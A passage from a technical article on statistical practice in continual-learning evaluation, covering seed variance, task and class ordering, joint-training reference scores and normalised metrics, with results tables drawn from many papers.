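| ARR | −25.5 | −34.3 to −16.8 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

The correction is necessary because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If three methods were equal to replay and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time. With 20 tests, this would happen 64% of the time. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the group at 5% or less. Ma and colleagues fixed the groups before analysing the results, so they couldn't make the correction milder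 by leaving out tests that had not reached significance.

A p-value threshold alone shouldn't decide whether two methods differ. PEGP trails replay by almost 20 points, and the interval for the difference excludes zero, but the corrected p-value is just above 0.05. The interval isn't corrected for multiple tests and assumes normality. Even so, PEGP is probably worse than replay here, and reporting "no difference" would be a mistake.

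Ma and colleagues used a separate rule to show that a method does no harm. They counted a method as no worse than plain fine-tuning on the new task if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay above −3 points. For Mistral, replay passed with a difference of +1.2 and an interval from −2.9 to 5.2. Failing this test would not have shown that replay was harmful.

Intervals across seeds also don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Ma and colleagues tested whether the effect of one design choice depended on another. This interaction was 64.7 points on the 23 old questions described earlier, with an interval from 38.7 to 90.6. On two other sets of 60 questions, it was −2.2, with an interval from −42.3 to 37.9. Running more seeds on the 23 questions would have made the first estimate look more certain without revealing this discrepancy.

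All these eight-seed results concern learning a single new task. In the same paper, Ma and colleagues ran a sequence of three tasks with only two seeds, and they call those results descriptive. With two seeds, the smallest possible p-value from a sign-flip test is 0.5.

### Spread depends on the setting and the metric

A method can be stable on one benchmark and erratic on another. Aouaidjia and colleagues ran the convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on three datasets with the class order fixed:

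| Dataset | Model | Seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 15 | 65.9 | 0.7 | 64.8 to 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 15 | 64.5 | 0.4 | 63.8 to 65.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 15 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 17.9 to 28.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformer | 15 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 29.3 to 32.9 |
| miniImageNet | Convolutional | 5 | 51.6 | 0.6 | 51.0 to 52.3 |
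| miniImageNet | Transformer | 5 | 57.0 | 0.3 | 56.7 to 57.5 |

The convolutional network's scores on CIFAR-100 span 10.6 points, while no other setting spans more than 3.6. Anyone who used the standard deviation from CIFAR-10 to plan the CIFAR-100 experiment would have run far too few seeds. The number of tasks can't be the only cause, because miniImageNet also had 20 tasks. But the miniImageNet experiment was task-incremental, which made it easier because the model only had to choose among the classes in a known task.

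On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the two models' variances is about 14, almost the same as in the temperature experiment. With 15 runs of each model instead of three, the F-test gives a p-value far below 0.001. The exact value isn't reliable, because the test is sensitive to departures from a normal distribution and the Transformer's scores aren't normally distributed. Thirteen of its 15 runs scored about 32 to 33%, and the other two scored 29.3%. Three runs drawn at random from the 15 would miss both low scores 63% of the time, and the model would then look steadier than it is.

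One metric can also vary more across seeds than another computed from the same runs. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) trained CMP, a language model that learns without full backpropagation, on 15 kinds of text in turn. They measured performance in bits per byte, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better, so positive backward transfer means forgetting. Three seeds gave backward transfer of 0.235, 0.235 and 0.251, but forward transfer of 0.596, 0.298 and 0.318, so Atmuri and Bhogarajula advise more caution about forward transfer. A paper needs to report the spread across seeds for every metric that supports its conclusions.

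### Lucky seeds and failed runs

Reporting only the best seed inflates a score, just as picking the best of many hyperparameter settings on the test set does. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, choosing the best of three runs adds about 1.7 points on average, and choosing the best of ten adds about 3. Islam and colleagues noted in 2017 that several well-known code libraries included tools for finding the best seed.

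Choosing a method based on a few runs and then reporting those same runs creates a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues' search on the random strings selected a combination that scored 23.4%, one point ahead of another combination. When they retrained both with a different task order for the final comparison, the selected combination scored 18.5% and the other scored 23.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to noise between seeds because the tasks in this collection are interchangeable by design. Ma and colleagues avoided reusing runs by choosing the baselines' settings with two seeds and comparing the methods with eight other seeds.

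Leaving out failed runs is another way of selecting lucky ones. One of Zhang and colleagues' combinations had a final accuracy of 6.8 ± 5.9 on the random strings, which they explain by saying that training collapsed with some seeds and went normally with others. The numbers are consistent with two runs at about 10% and one at zero. Dropping the failed run would then have raised the mean by about half, to about 10%. Zhang and colleagues kept it in and said that the mean describes a mixture of two behaviours, though reporting each run's score would be clearer still.

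Ma and colleagues also reported a run that failed. In one setting for Mistral, one of the eight runs did not learn the new task. Mean accuracy on that task was 86.6%, compared with 92 to 93% in three closely related settings.

Excluding runs can be justified if the rule is clear and applies to every method. Atmuri and Bhogarajula required each model to predict text better than a simple table of byte-pair frequencies before they measured its forgetting. Their Transformer baselines failed this check when trained on 150,000 bytes of text, so they raised the limit to 3.8 million bytes for all the models, including their own. They disclosed the exclusion and the reason for it. The failed runs would have shown little about forgetting, because those models hadn't learned the text properly.

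A small experiment may also miss failures altogether. If three runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. With eight successful runs the limit is 31%, and with 15 it is 18%.

### Numbers copied from other papers

Researchers often save computation by copying baseline scores from earlier papers. To check how reproducible such scores are, Li and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods in their software library, followed the original settings, and ran each method with five seeds. Of the 28 scores they compared with published ones, 24 were within two points.

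The new scores were lower in 16 cases and higher in 12, with an average change of −0.35 points. If most of the original papers had reported lucky seeds, the new scores should have been lower more consistently. The result is fairly reassuring about the published numbers, at least for methods well known enough to be included in such a library.

Two points is still a large error when the methods being compared are close. These are some of the published and reproduced accuracies, in percent:

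| Method | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 83.83 | 82.85 |
| DualPrompt | 83.05 | 83.22 |
| ER-AML | 24.30 | 18.07 |
| ER-ACE | 25.80 | 26.04 |
| GPM | 72.48 | 74.43 |
| TRGP | 74.46 | 78.22 |

L2P and DualPrompt swap places. The gap between ER-AML and ER-ACE, two replay methods from the same paper, grows from 1.5 points to 8.0. The gap between GPM and TRGP, which both restrict the direction of updates, nearly doubles. Li and colleagues attribute some of the variation to original papers that used only one seed. They don't give the spread of their own five runs in this comparison, so readers can't tell which changes exceed the noise.

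Copied scores can also come from a different kind of experiment. Aouaidjia and colleagues took their CIFAR baselines from the paper that introduced OnPro, an online (single-pass) method, but trained their own model for 30 epochs per task. Matching that paper's 15 runs didn't make the training comparable. OnPro also stores 100 old examples while their method stores none, so each method has an advantage over the other.

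The scores are also too imprecise for a close comparison. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional version scored 22.3% and OnPro 22.7%, which Aouaidjia and colleagues call "on par". If OnPro's ±0.7 is a standard deviation over 15 runs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse than OnPro to 1.9 points better. Pairing by seed isn't possible with a copied mean, because it requires the individual scores.

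### When each run is expensive

With large models, even three runs per method may cost more than a research group can afford. A limited budget doesn't make a single run more informative, but there are cheaper ways to learn something about the noise in the results.

Ma and colleagues could do 256 runs because each one trained only small added matrices for 128 updates. For longer experiments, a pilot with a smaller model or a shorter sequence can give a rough standard deviation for planning. The pilot should closely resemble the main experiment, because the spread differed so much between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

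A short task sequence can also narrow the list of methods. Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings of 17 combinations after 10 tasks in their search with the rankings after 100 tasks in the final experiment. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.95, even though the task order had changed. Some combinations still moved by up to five places, so the short sequence was good at identifying weak methods but couldn't determine the order of the best ones. The remaining compute is better used on extra seeds for the few methods with similar results.

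A factorial design gets more information from each run. Zhang and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four mechanisms, with three seeds each. On each collection, 24 of the 48 runs used a given mechanism and 24 didn't, so comparing the two groups gave its average effect. On the random strings, the standard error of that effect was 0.75 points. Comparing just two combinations with three runs each would have given a standard error of about 2.1. Merged LoRA raised accuracy by 5.9 points on average, far more than the standard error. The standard error is only approximate because the calculation assumes the same spread for every combination, which wasn't true here.

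A paper with only one run per method should say so and avoid ranking methods whose scores are close. Large differences may still be convincing. In Atmuri and Bhogarajula's main comparison, forgetting was 2.25 bits per byte for a Transformer with online EWC and 0.15 for CMP, but the paper gives no spread for either. CMP's standard deviation in the earlier three-seed experiment was 0.009, so the Transformer's forgetting would have to vary enormously between seeds for chance to explain a gap of 2.1.

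## The order of tasks and classes

Changing the order of tasks changes the problem itself, unlike changing the seed for the starting weights. The network starts each task from different weights and has a different number of later tasks in which to forget it. If all the runs use one order, adding seeds makes their mean a more precise estimate for that order, but it may still be far off for other orders.

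An experimenter can change the order in two ways: by rearranging fixed tasks, or by assigning the classes to different tasks. Most class-incremental experiments shuffle the list of classes and then cut it into tasks, which does both at once. With N classes in K tasks of M classes each, the number of possible sequences is

N! / (M!)ᴷ

because the order of classes within a task doesn't matter. Six classes in three tasks give 720/8, or 90, sequences. These are 15 ways of grouping the classes into pairs, each with 6 possible orders. For 100 classes in ten tasks, the number is about 10⁹².

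Some task collections have almost no order effect by design. Zhang and colleagues built one of their collections by shuffling 5,000 real questions from ten sources and then cutting them into 100 tasks, so reordering the tasks is little different from changing the seed. In their collection about fictional entities, each task has its own topic, so order could matter, but they used the same order for all three seeds.

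### Rearranging fixed tasks

*Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022) trained a model to answer different types of questions about images, one type after another. It compared five orders, each ending with a different task. The order changed the final accuracy of sequential fine-tuning by more than 15% and that of EWC by 10%, but affected replay methods less. The last task probably explains much of this variation, since sequential fine-tuning retains it best and does better on older tasks that resemble it.

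Task order can change what a model is good at even when it barely affects average accuracy. When the same paper divided the questions by subject, average accuracy hardly changed with the order, but the standard deviation for single subjects such as animals or sports was up to 30 times as large.

In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) used small networks and artificial images of stripes to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. Each task was to sort the images into two categories. In the first experiment, they made 21 sets of three tasks and swapped the last two in each set. On average, one order had 0.11 more forgetting and 0.06 lower accuracy than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

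Their second experiment controlled for seed variation. For each of 14 sets of six tasks, they trained a baseline network, a second network with the same order and a new seed, and a third with a new order and a new seed. A new seed alone changed average forgetting by 0.005 and average accuracy by 0.05. Changing the order as well changed both significantly more (p = 0.012 for each). This is good evidence that order has an effect beyond that of the seed, at least for small networks on artificial tasks.

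Bell and Lawrence also tried to find good orders. They expected less forgetting when neighbouring tasks were similar, but found the opposite. They then measured the distance from task j to task k as gₖᵀHⱼgₖ, where Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of task j's loss after training on it and gₖ is the gradient of task k's loss at that point. In all four settings, the order with the largest total distance had less forgetting than the one with the smallest, by 0.065 on the striped images, 0.098 on MNIST, 0.105 on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 on CIFAR-100. (Their text gives 0.011 for CIFAR-10, but 0.105 fits the other entries in their table.) The best order was significantly better than a random one only on MNIST.

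The effect of order was smaller on CIFAR-100, which was split into ten tasks, than on CIFAR-10, which was split into five. Longer sequences may be less sensitive to order, but the datasets also differed.

Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, offer an explanation for why dissimilar neighbours can help. They study linear models for which some set of weights w* solves every task exactly. Training on a task until it is solved moves the weights from wₜ₋₁ to the nearest point wₜ that solves it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

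‖wₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²

A longer step therefore brings the weights closer to the joint solution, and a dissimilar task tends to require a longer step. In experiments on random data and on CIFAR-100 features from a pretrained network, always choosing the most dissimilar remaining task reduced the average loss faster than a random order. But Tsipory and colleagues also built collections of tasks for which this rule fails badly in a single pass, while random orders still converge.

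### Which classes share a task

In task-incremental learning, the assignment of classes to tasks changes the test. The model has to tell cats from dogs if they share a task, but not if cats are grouped with lorries and dogs are in another task. In class-incremental learning, the final test is always a choice among all the classes, so the assignment affects only the training.

This effect can still be large. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) trained Learning without Forgetting on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with the classes in alphabetical order, in a common random order, or grouped so that similar classes shared a task. Forgetting was much worse with the grouped classes. The survey *Class-incremental learning* also found that accuracy can be significantly lower when classes are ordered by meaning. This is probably because a task made up only of flowers teaches the network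 features of little use for vehicles, so learning vehicles next changes those features more.

The common random order comes from iCaRL, whose code sets the seed to 1993 just before shuffling the classes. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022), which introduced MEMO, lists eight earlier papers that follow this convention and uses it for its own main comparison. Sharing an order makes results easier to compare, but researchers across the field can then adapt their methods to that one sequence. The MEMO paper repeated its CIFAR-100 comparison with five other seeds, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

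### Running all 90 sequences

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, used a problem small enough to test every sequence. They took six classes from CIFAR-100, divided them into three tasks of two, and trained each method on all 90 sequences. They then compared the results with those from three customary seeds for the class order: 0, 42 and 1993. These are the final average accuracies, in percent:

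| Method | Lowest of 90 | Highest of 90 | Lowest of three seeds | Highest of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.83 | 92.50 | 83.83 | 87.33 |
| CODA-Prompt | 64.67 | 87.00 | 76.83 | 81.83 |
| RanPAC | 98.50 | 98.83 | 98.67 | 98.83 |
| EWC | 12.50 | 39.00 | 26.17 | 27.50 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 16.83 | 45.50 | 24.17 | 34.17 |
| iCaRL | 36.33 | 53.33 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
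| MEMO | 21.83 | 56.67 | 36.50 | 51.17 |

The first three methods start from a pretrained model. L2P's accuracy varied by more than 20 points, but a paper using the three seeds would have reported a range of 3.5 points. For iCaRL, the three seeds gave identical scores, although the full range was 17 points. With those seeds, EWC also had a higher minimum than Dynamically Expandable Representation, although its true minimum was lower.

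RanPAC's results barely changed with the order, probably because it relies on class averages, which don't depend on when a class arrives as long as the features are fixed. Sensitivity to order therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

Some of the contrast between the columns arises because a range tends to widen with more results. If scores are roughly normally distributed, 90 results span about five standard deviations and three span about 1.7, so three random sequences should cover about a third of the full range. The customary seeds covered 17% of it for L2P and 5% for EWC, but 42% for MEMO. The full ranges also include some seed variation, because Lai and colleagues don't describe repeat runs of each sequence.

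### Building an easy and a hard sequence

Three random sequences usually miss the extremes, so Lai and colleagues propose searching for them. Their protocol, EDGE, tests each method on an easy sequence, a hard one and a random one. It needs only the class names. CLIP's text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the two classes are.

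For the hard sequence, EDGE first clusters the class names and keeps similar classes in the same task as far as the task sizes allow. It starts with the task least similar to the others, then repeatedly adds the remaining task with the lowest similarity. It tries several levels of clustering and keeps the sequence with the lowest total similarity between neighbouring tasks. For the easy sequence, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and puts similar tasks next to each other. This takes about half a second for 100 classes in ten tasks.

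EDGE changes both the order of tasks and which classes share a task, while Bell and Lawrence and Tsipory and colleagues only reordered fixed tasks. This difference may explain why their results seem to contradict EDGE's assumption that similar neighbouring tasks make a sequence easier. The total similarity over all pairs of classes is fixed, so moving similar classes into different tasks raises the similarity between tasks. The way EDGE groups classes may therefore explain most of its effect, and its rule for neighbouring tasks may contribute little.

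On the six-class problem, EDGE found a range of 72.83% to 92.00% for L2P, close to the true range. For EWC, it found the exact minimum of 12.50%, but its easy sequence reached 28.17%, far below the true maximum of 39.00%. It can also miss both extremes. On a set of bird photographs, MEMO's scores spanned 2.0 points with EDGE and 2.2 points with the usual three seeds.

Class names can be a poor guide to appearance. The rank correlation between name similarity and image similarity was 0.59 on a dataset of stages of an eye disease and 0.28 on a dataset of skin lesions. Replacing the names with short visual descriptions written by a language model raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.65.

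### What a few random orders can estimate

If every sequence has the same chance of selection, the sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the mean over all sequences, even with a sample of three. Lai and colleagues conclude that sampling a few random sequences gives a biased mean, but the errors they found are specific to the seeds 0, 42 and 1993. These errors still matter because papers that reuse those seeds on the same dataset will repeat them. Drawing new orders, and more of them, would address this problem.

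They also calculate that estimating the mean accuracy over sequences of 100 classes to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take about 20,000 random sequences. Their condition for the number of sequences L is approximately

L ≥ ln(2Q/δ) / (2ε²)

where Q is the number of possible sequences, ε is the tolerance and δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. Q enters because their proof allows for Q separate chances of error, but there is only one mean to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives the condition without Q:

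L ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This gives about 184 sequences for the same tolerance and confidence. Even with Q, using the exact number of sequences for ten tasks of ten classes gives about 10,800. The higher figure comes from an approximation that omits the division by (M!)ᴷ.

Even 184 orders is more than is usually needed for a tolerance of 0.1 (ten percentage points), because Hoeffding's inequality allows for accuracies anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the standard deviation across orders is 4 points, as L2P's range on the six-class problem roughly suggests, the accuracy from a single random order usually falls within 8 points of the mean. Three orders give a margin of about 4.5 points, and estimating the mean to within one point would take about 60.

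The paper's formula for the spread makes the problem look worse because it divides the sum of squared deviations by 3 instead of 2, which underestimates the variance by a third on average.

By contrast, EDGE's standard deviation overstates how much scores vary across random orders. Lai and colleagues ran L2P on 600 random orders of the bird classes. EDGE's hard sequence scored 58.5% and its easy one 72.3%. Only six random orders scored lower than the hard sequence, with a minimum of 57.55%, and none scored higher than the easy one. If the scores are roughly normal, 600 results span about six standard deviations, so the standard deviation across random orders was at most about 2.4 points. EDGE's is calculated from three scores, including the hard and easy ones, so it must be at least 5.6 points, even if the formula divides by three rather than two.

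Three sequences chosen to be extreme describe a range of accuracies, but they don't estimate how much accuracy varies across random orders, and a confidence interval based on them would be meaningless. On the six-class problem, EDGE's three sequences described the distribution of the 90 results about as well as five or six random ones, but that advantage may not hold on larger problems.

EDGE is more useful as a stress test. Three random orders have only a 27% chance of including one from the worst tenth, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 orders. On the bird photographs, EDGE's hard sequence reached the worst 1% of orders for L2P in a single run.

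### New orders or more seeds

Suppose an experimenter draws O random orders and trains S times on each, with a new seed every time. If order and seed contribute independently to the score, the variance of the overall mean is

(order variance)/O + (seed variance)/(O × S)

More seeds reduce only the second term, while more orders reduce both.

Aouaidjia and colleagues provide realistic numbers, because they varied the seed and the class order separately. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of their convolutional network across seeds was 0.7 points. With one seed and five class orders, its accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 69.7%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3 points across orders. The table applies the formula to 15 runs with these values, and then with the two values exchanged:

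| Orders × seeds per order | Standard error, order 3.0 and seed 0.7 | Standard error, order 0.7 and seed 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 15 | 3.0 | 1.04 |
| 3 × 5 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| 5 × 3 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 15 × 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

With a fixed number of runs, using a new order for every run is best in both columns, though the advantage is small when seeds cause most of the variation. A small error bar can be misleading when every run uses the same order. Fifteen seeds on one order give an apparent standard error of 0.7/√15, or about 0.2 points, but by the formula, the uncertainty is about 3 points when their mean is used to estimate the average over random orders.

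Order isn't always the larger source of variation. On CIFAR-100, the same network scored from 17.9% to 28.5% across 15 seeds, but only from 28.8% to 31.9% across five orders. Oddly, the lowest score across orders was higher than the highest across seeds. The order used in the seed experiment may have been unusually hard, or the seed used in the order experiment unusually lucky. We can't tell which from these results, because each experiment varied only the seed or only the order.

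Separating the effect of task order from the effect of the seed requires at least two seeds on each of several orders. The variance between seeds within an order, averaged over the orders, estimates the seed variance. With S seeds per order, the variance of the order means estimates the order variance plus 1/S of the seed variance. For example, if the order means have a variance of 9, the seed variance is 4 and S is 2, the order variance is about 9 − 4/2 = 7, a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

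Tamajo and colleagues used a design of this kind, combining every class sequence with every storage rule and seed. *Efficient Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning with Retrospective Feature Synthesis* (2024) varied the order and the training seed separately and found that both had small effects, but it tested only three settings of each.

Other papers use one seed to set both the task order and the starting values of the trainable parameters. *Read Between the Layers* (2023) does this with seeds 1993 to 1997. Final accuracy hardly changed across seeds on most of its seven datasets, so neither source can have mattered much there. It varied most on a dataset whose five tasks came from very different domains. The paper attributes this to task order, because the method adapts its features to whichever task comes first, but the starting values changed along with the order, so they could also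 have contributed.

### Fixed orders and reporting

A single order is the right choice when the problem fixes the order. For example, a model that learns news articles year by year will never see articles from 2025 before those from 2020. Random orders would add variation that no user will experience, so extra runs are more useful for testing more seeds. One history is only one example, though, so a general claim also needs results from other datasets or periods.

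An order can also be a design choice. Bell and Lawrence assume that the developer can choose the next task. When the developer has this choice, the order is a hyperparameter, and the developer should select it on validation data and count the trials toward the tuning budget.

A paper should sometimes publish the task or class orders themselves, not just the seed, because the same seed can produce a different shuffle in another software library. *Gradient-Semantic Compensation for Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which is about models that label every pixel of an image, prints all five of its class orders and gives the mean and spread of the results across them.

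A paper should state whether every method was tested on the same orders. Using the same orders allows paired comparisons and shows whether the better method depends on the order. Lai and colleagues found that it did on the bird photographs. Over three random orders, RanPAC averaged 89.5% and MOS, another method based on a pretrained model, averaged 89.1%. With EDGE's sequences, RanPAC stayed between 89.3% and 89.9%, while MOS ranged from 87.7% to 90.2%. RanPAC is therefore the safer choice if the order is unpredictable, but MOS may be slightly better if the developer can choose an easy order.

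A paper should report the standard deviation across orders separately from the standard deviation across seeds, and give the number of orders and seeds. It should also report the result on the worst order. This differs from worst-task accuracy, because an order with a good average can still have very low accuracy on one task. The worst result from 20 orders will usually be lower than the worst from three, so comparing methods by their worst order requires the same number of orders for each. If the paper includes a deliberately hard order, it should report that score on a separate line and exclude it from the mean over random orders.

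## Joint training and other reference points

A final accuracy of 60% may be excellent or poor, depending on what the same network could learn from the same data without having to take the tasks in turn. Joint training provides this comparison. If J is its score in percent, it splits a method's error into two parts:

100 − ACC = (100 − J) + (J − ACC)

The first part reflects the limits of the model, the data and the training recipe. The second is the loss due to sequential training.

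*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for networks that saw each image once, with one class per task. Experience replay with 500 stored examples scored 40.6% on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% on CIFAR-100, while joint training scored 74.2% and 33.0%. On CIFAR-100, joint training still leaves 67.0 of replay's 87.5 points of error, and sequential training accounts for the other 20.5. Replay's very low score there therefore comes mostly from the difficulty of learning 100 classes in a single pass. On CIFAR-10, sequential training accounts for 33.6 of 59.4 points.

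### Which joint run to use

A single run on all the data, starting from the same weights as the sequential methods, is the right reference for final accuracy. Average incremental accuracy needs a reference at every stage, because the early stages have fewer classes and are easier. To get these references, the experimenter retrains after each task on all the data so far. With K equal tasks, one pass at every stage takes K(K+1)/2 tasks' worth of data. For ten tasks that is 55, compared with 10 for one pass of the single run.

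Retraining at each stage can start from scratch or from the previous stage's weights. The choice affects the score, as Cho and colleagues' results with large buffers showed, so researchers should report which version they used.

For online learning, the natural reference is joint training with one pass over the shuffled data. Comparing against joint training with many passes would mix the effect of training on the data in sequence with the effect of seeing each example only once. Reporting both joint scores separates these effects.

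The joint run should also have the same information at test time as the methods it is compared with. Even joint training does slightly better on Split MNIST when the model is given the task identity.

### Why the upper bound can be beaten

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) proves that joint training is optimal if some set of weights w* minimises the loss of every task. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, Σᵢ αᵢLᵢ(w), with positive coefficients αᵢ. This sum is at its minimum at w*, and other weights can match that minimum only if they also minimise every Lᵢ, so any solution to the joint problem solves every task.

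The theorem is about exact minimisation of the training loss, but a real joint run may stop too early or use a poor learning rate. A low training loss also doesn't guarantee high test accuracy, and the order of tasks can lead a network to a solution that works better on test data. In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a continual learner outperformed its jointly trained counterpart in some settings, and the paper uses the more accurate term "soft upper bound".

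Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, found a case where adding a task hurt joint training. They trained networks on unlabelled images to produce features unaffected by a given kind of change, such as cropping or added noise, and treated each of five kinds of change as one task. They then trained a linear classifier on the features. On CIFAR-10, joint training on all five tasks gave 50.6% accuracy, while sequential training with distillation gave between 52.2% and 60.9%, depending on the task order.

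Both approaches had the same total number of epochs, so a shortage of training doesn't explain the gap. Joint training without the greyscale task reached 59.6%, and cropping alone reached 53.6%. The final test measured classification, which none of the five tasks trained directly, so a network could do well on all five and still have features that are worse for classification.

The gap was larger in experiments on real robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They used one sequence of five tasks for a single arm and another of five tasks for two arms. Experience replay scored 97.2 out of 100 on both sequences, while joint training scored 82.6 and 83.2. Each of these runs took 24,000 training steps.

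On the single-arm sequence, one task accounts for 13.3 of the 14.6 points between joint training and replay. Joint training scored 33.3 at pressing a button, and replay scored 100. Too little practice is an unlikely cause, because the joint run spent about 4,800 steps on the button task and the replay run about 4,600. Zhu and colleagues blame conflicting gradients between tasks. But all the runs shared one peak learning rate and one seed, so an unlucky seed or a poorly suited learning rate could also explain the joint run's result. On the two-arm sequence, replay was ahead on every task, so bad luck on a single task would explain less of the gap.

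Results for language models are mixed. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to detect mental-health problems, emotions and sentiment, and found that sequential training clearly beat joint training. It attributes the difference to interference between the tasks. *TRACE* (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics, medicine and code, with one task order. Sequential fine-tuning won one of five comparisons, by 38.4 to 38.2, and lost the other four by 2.9 to 8.9 points. Joint training is therefore still a sensible target for language models, but it's possible for a method to exceed it. The joint run needs the same tuning budget as the methods it's supposed to bound.

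### Matching joint training with a frozen model

Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, report class-incremental results that reach the joint score without fine-tuning anything. Their method, KLDA, uses a frozen pretrained model to turn each example into a feature vector. A fixed random transformation then maps the vector into a space with more dimensions, where classes are easier to separate. In that space, KLDA records the mean μ꜀ of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. It assigns a new example x to the class with the highest value of

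xᵀΣ⁻¹μ꜀ − ½ μ꜀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ꜀

Momeni and Liu tested it on four text collections, using BART-base, a small language model, and no stored examples. CLINC, Banking and HWU contain user requests in 150, 77 and 64 classes, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia text in 70. They divided each collection into seven to ten tasks. VAG, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested, generates imitation examples of old tasks. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

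| Method | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 42.1 | 31.8 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| VAG | 76.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Nearest class mean | 83.6 | 71.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| KLDA | 95.9 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 87.3 |
| KLDA, ensemble | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Joint training | 95.3 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 88.6 |

The ensemble beats joint training on three of the four collections, but it combines several classifiers while the joint score comes from a single model. A single KLDA classifier beats joint training on two collections and does worse on the other two. With two larger language models, T5-3B and Mistral-7B, the ensemble scores higher than joint training in four of eight comparisons and lower in the other four, with differences of at most 1.5 points. For text classification of this kind, there is now almost no gap between continual learning and joint training.

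On images, the ensemble matched joint training on CIFAR-10 and on a set of car photographs, but trailed it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The gaps were 1.3 and 2.6 points with the smaller of two image models, and 1.5 and 3.3 points with the larger one, so a bigger model of the same family didn't narrow them.

These gaps measure how much accuracy KLDA loses by leaving the features unchanged, not by training sequentially. KLDA computes its means and covariances from sums over examples, which are the same in any order, so joint training would produce the same classifier and the same score. A method that replaces fine-tuning therefore needs two joint references, one trained with that method and one trained with the best available method.

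### The normalised score

To compare results across datasets, researchers can place each method on a scale from sequential fine-tuning to joint training:

N = (M − S) / (J − S)

A method's score can be normalized as N = (M − S)/(J − S), where M is the method's score, S is that of sequential fine-tuning and J is that of joint training. A method with N = 0 does no better than sequential fine-tuning, and one with N = 1 matches joint training. If S is 20, M is 60 and J is 70, then N is 40/50, or 0.80. If the experimenter tunes joint training badly and it reaches only 64, N rises to 40/44, or 0.91. This makes the method look better, cutting its distance from N = 1 by about half, though its accuracy hasn't changed.

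Noise in the reference scores has a similar effect. If the three scores have independent standard errors σ_M, σ_S and σ_J, the standard error of N is approximately

√( σ_M² + N²σ_J² + (1 − N)²σ_S² ) / (J − S)

When N is close to 1, error in the joint score affects N almost as much as error in the method's own score, while error in the sequential fine-tuning score hardly matters, so running a strong method with ten seeds and joint training with one makes little sense. With standard errors of 2 points on all three scores, N in the example above has a standard error of 0.05. If S were 60, M 68 and J 70, N would still be 0.80, but its standard error would be 0.26.

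An error in J or S can't change the ranking of methods on one dataset, because all the methods share the same references. It can change comparisons between datasets, and also the ranking when a paper averages N over several datasets.

Raw scores must accompany N because very different results can give the same value. Scores of 68, 69.6 and 70 also give 0.80, but there the choice of method changes the score by at most two points. The raw gap and N can also rank results differently. In the one-pass results above, experience replay was fewer points below joint training on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but its N was lower (0.36 against 0.48) because joint training gained less over sequential fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

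Some papers divide a method's score by the joint score without subtracting a lower reference. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues do this in a row labelled "Gap Covered". Leaving out the lower reference makes little difference in their class-incremental experiments, where sequential fine-tuning scores 10% or less. But in the task-incremental version of Split MNIST, sequential fine-tuning would get 85% on this measure, even though it does nothing to prevent forgetting.

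N can't be calculated without a joint score. Wiest's main comparison on ImageNet-R gives 29% for sequential fine-tuning and 63% for the best version of EWC. That is a large improvement, but the table has no joint-training column, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

### Baselines that need little or no training

The lower reference can also fail. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, using a large pretrained model and LoRA. Sequential fine-tuning barely forgot anything. These are the final success rates on three sets of tasks, in percent, averaged over three seeds. The first row follows from the gains that the paper reports:

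| Method | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
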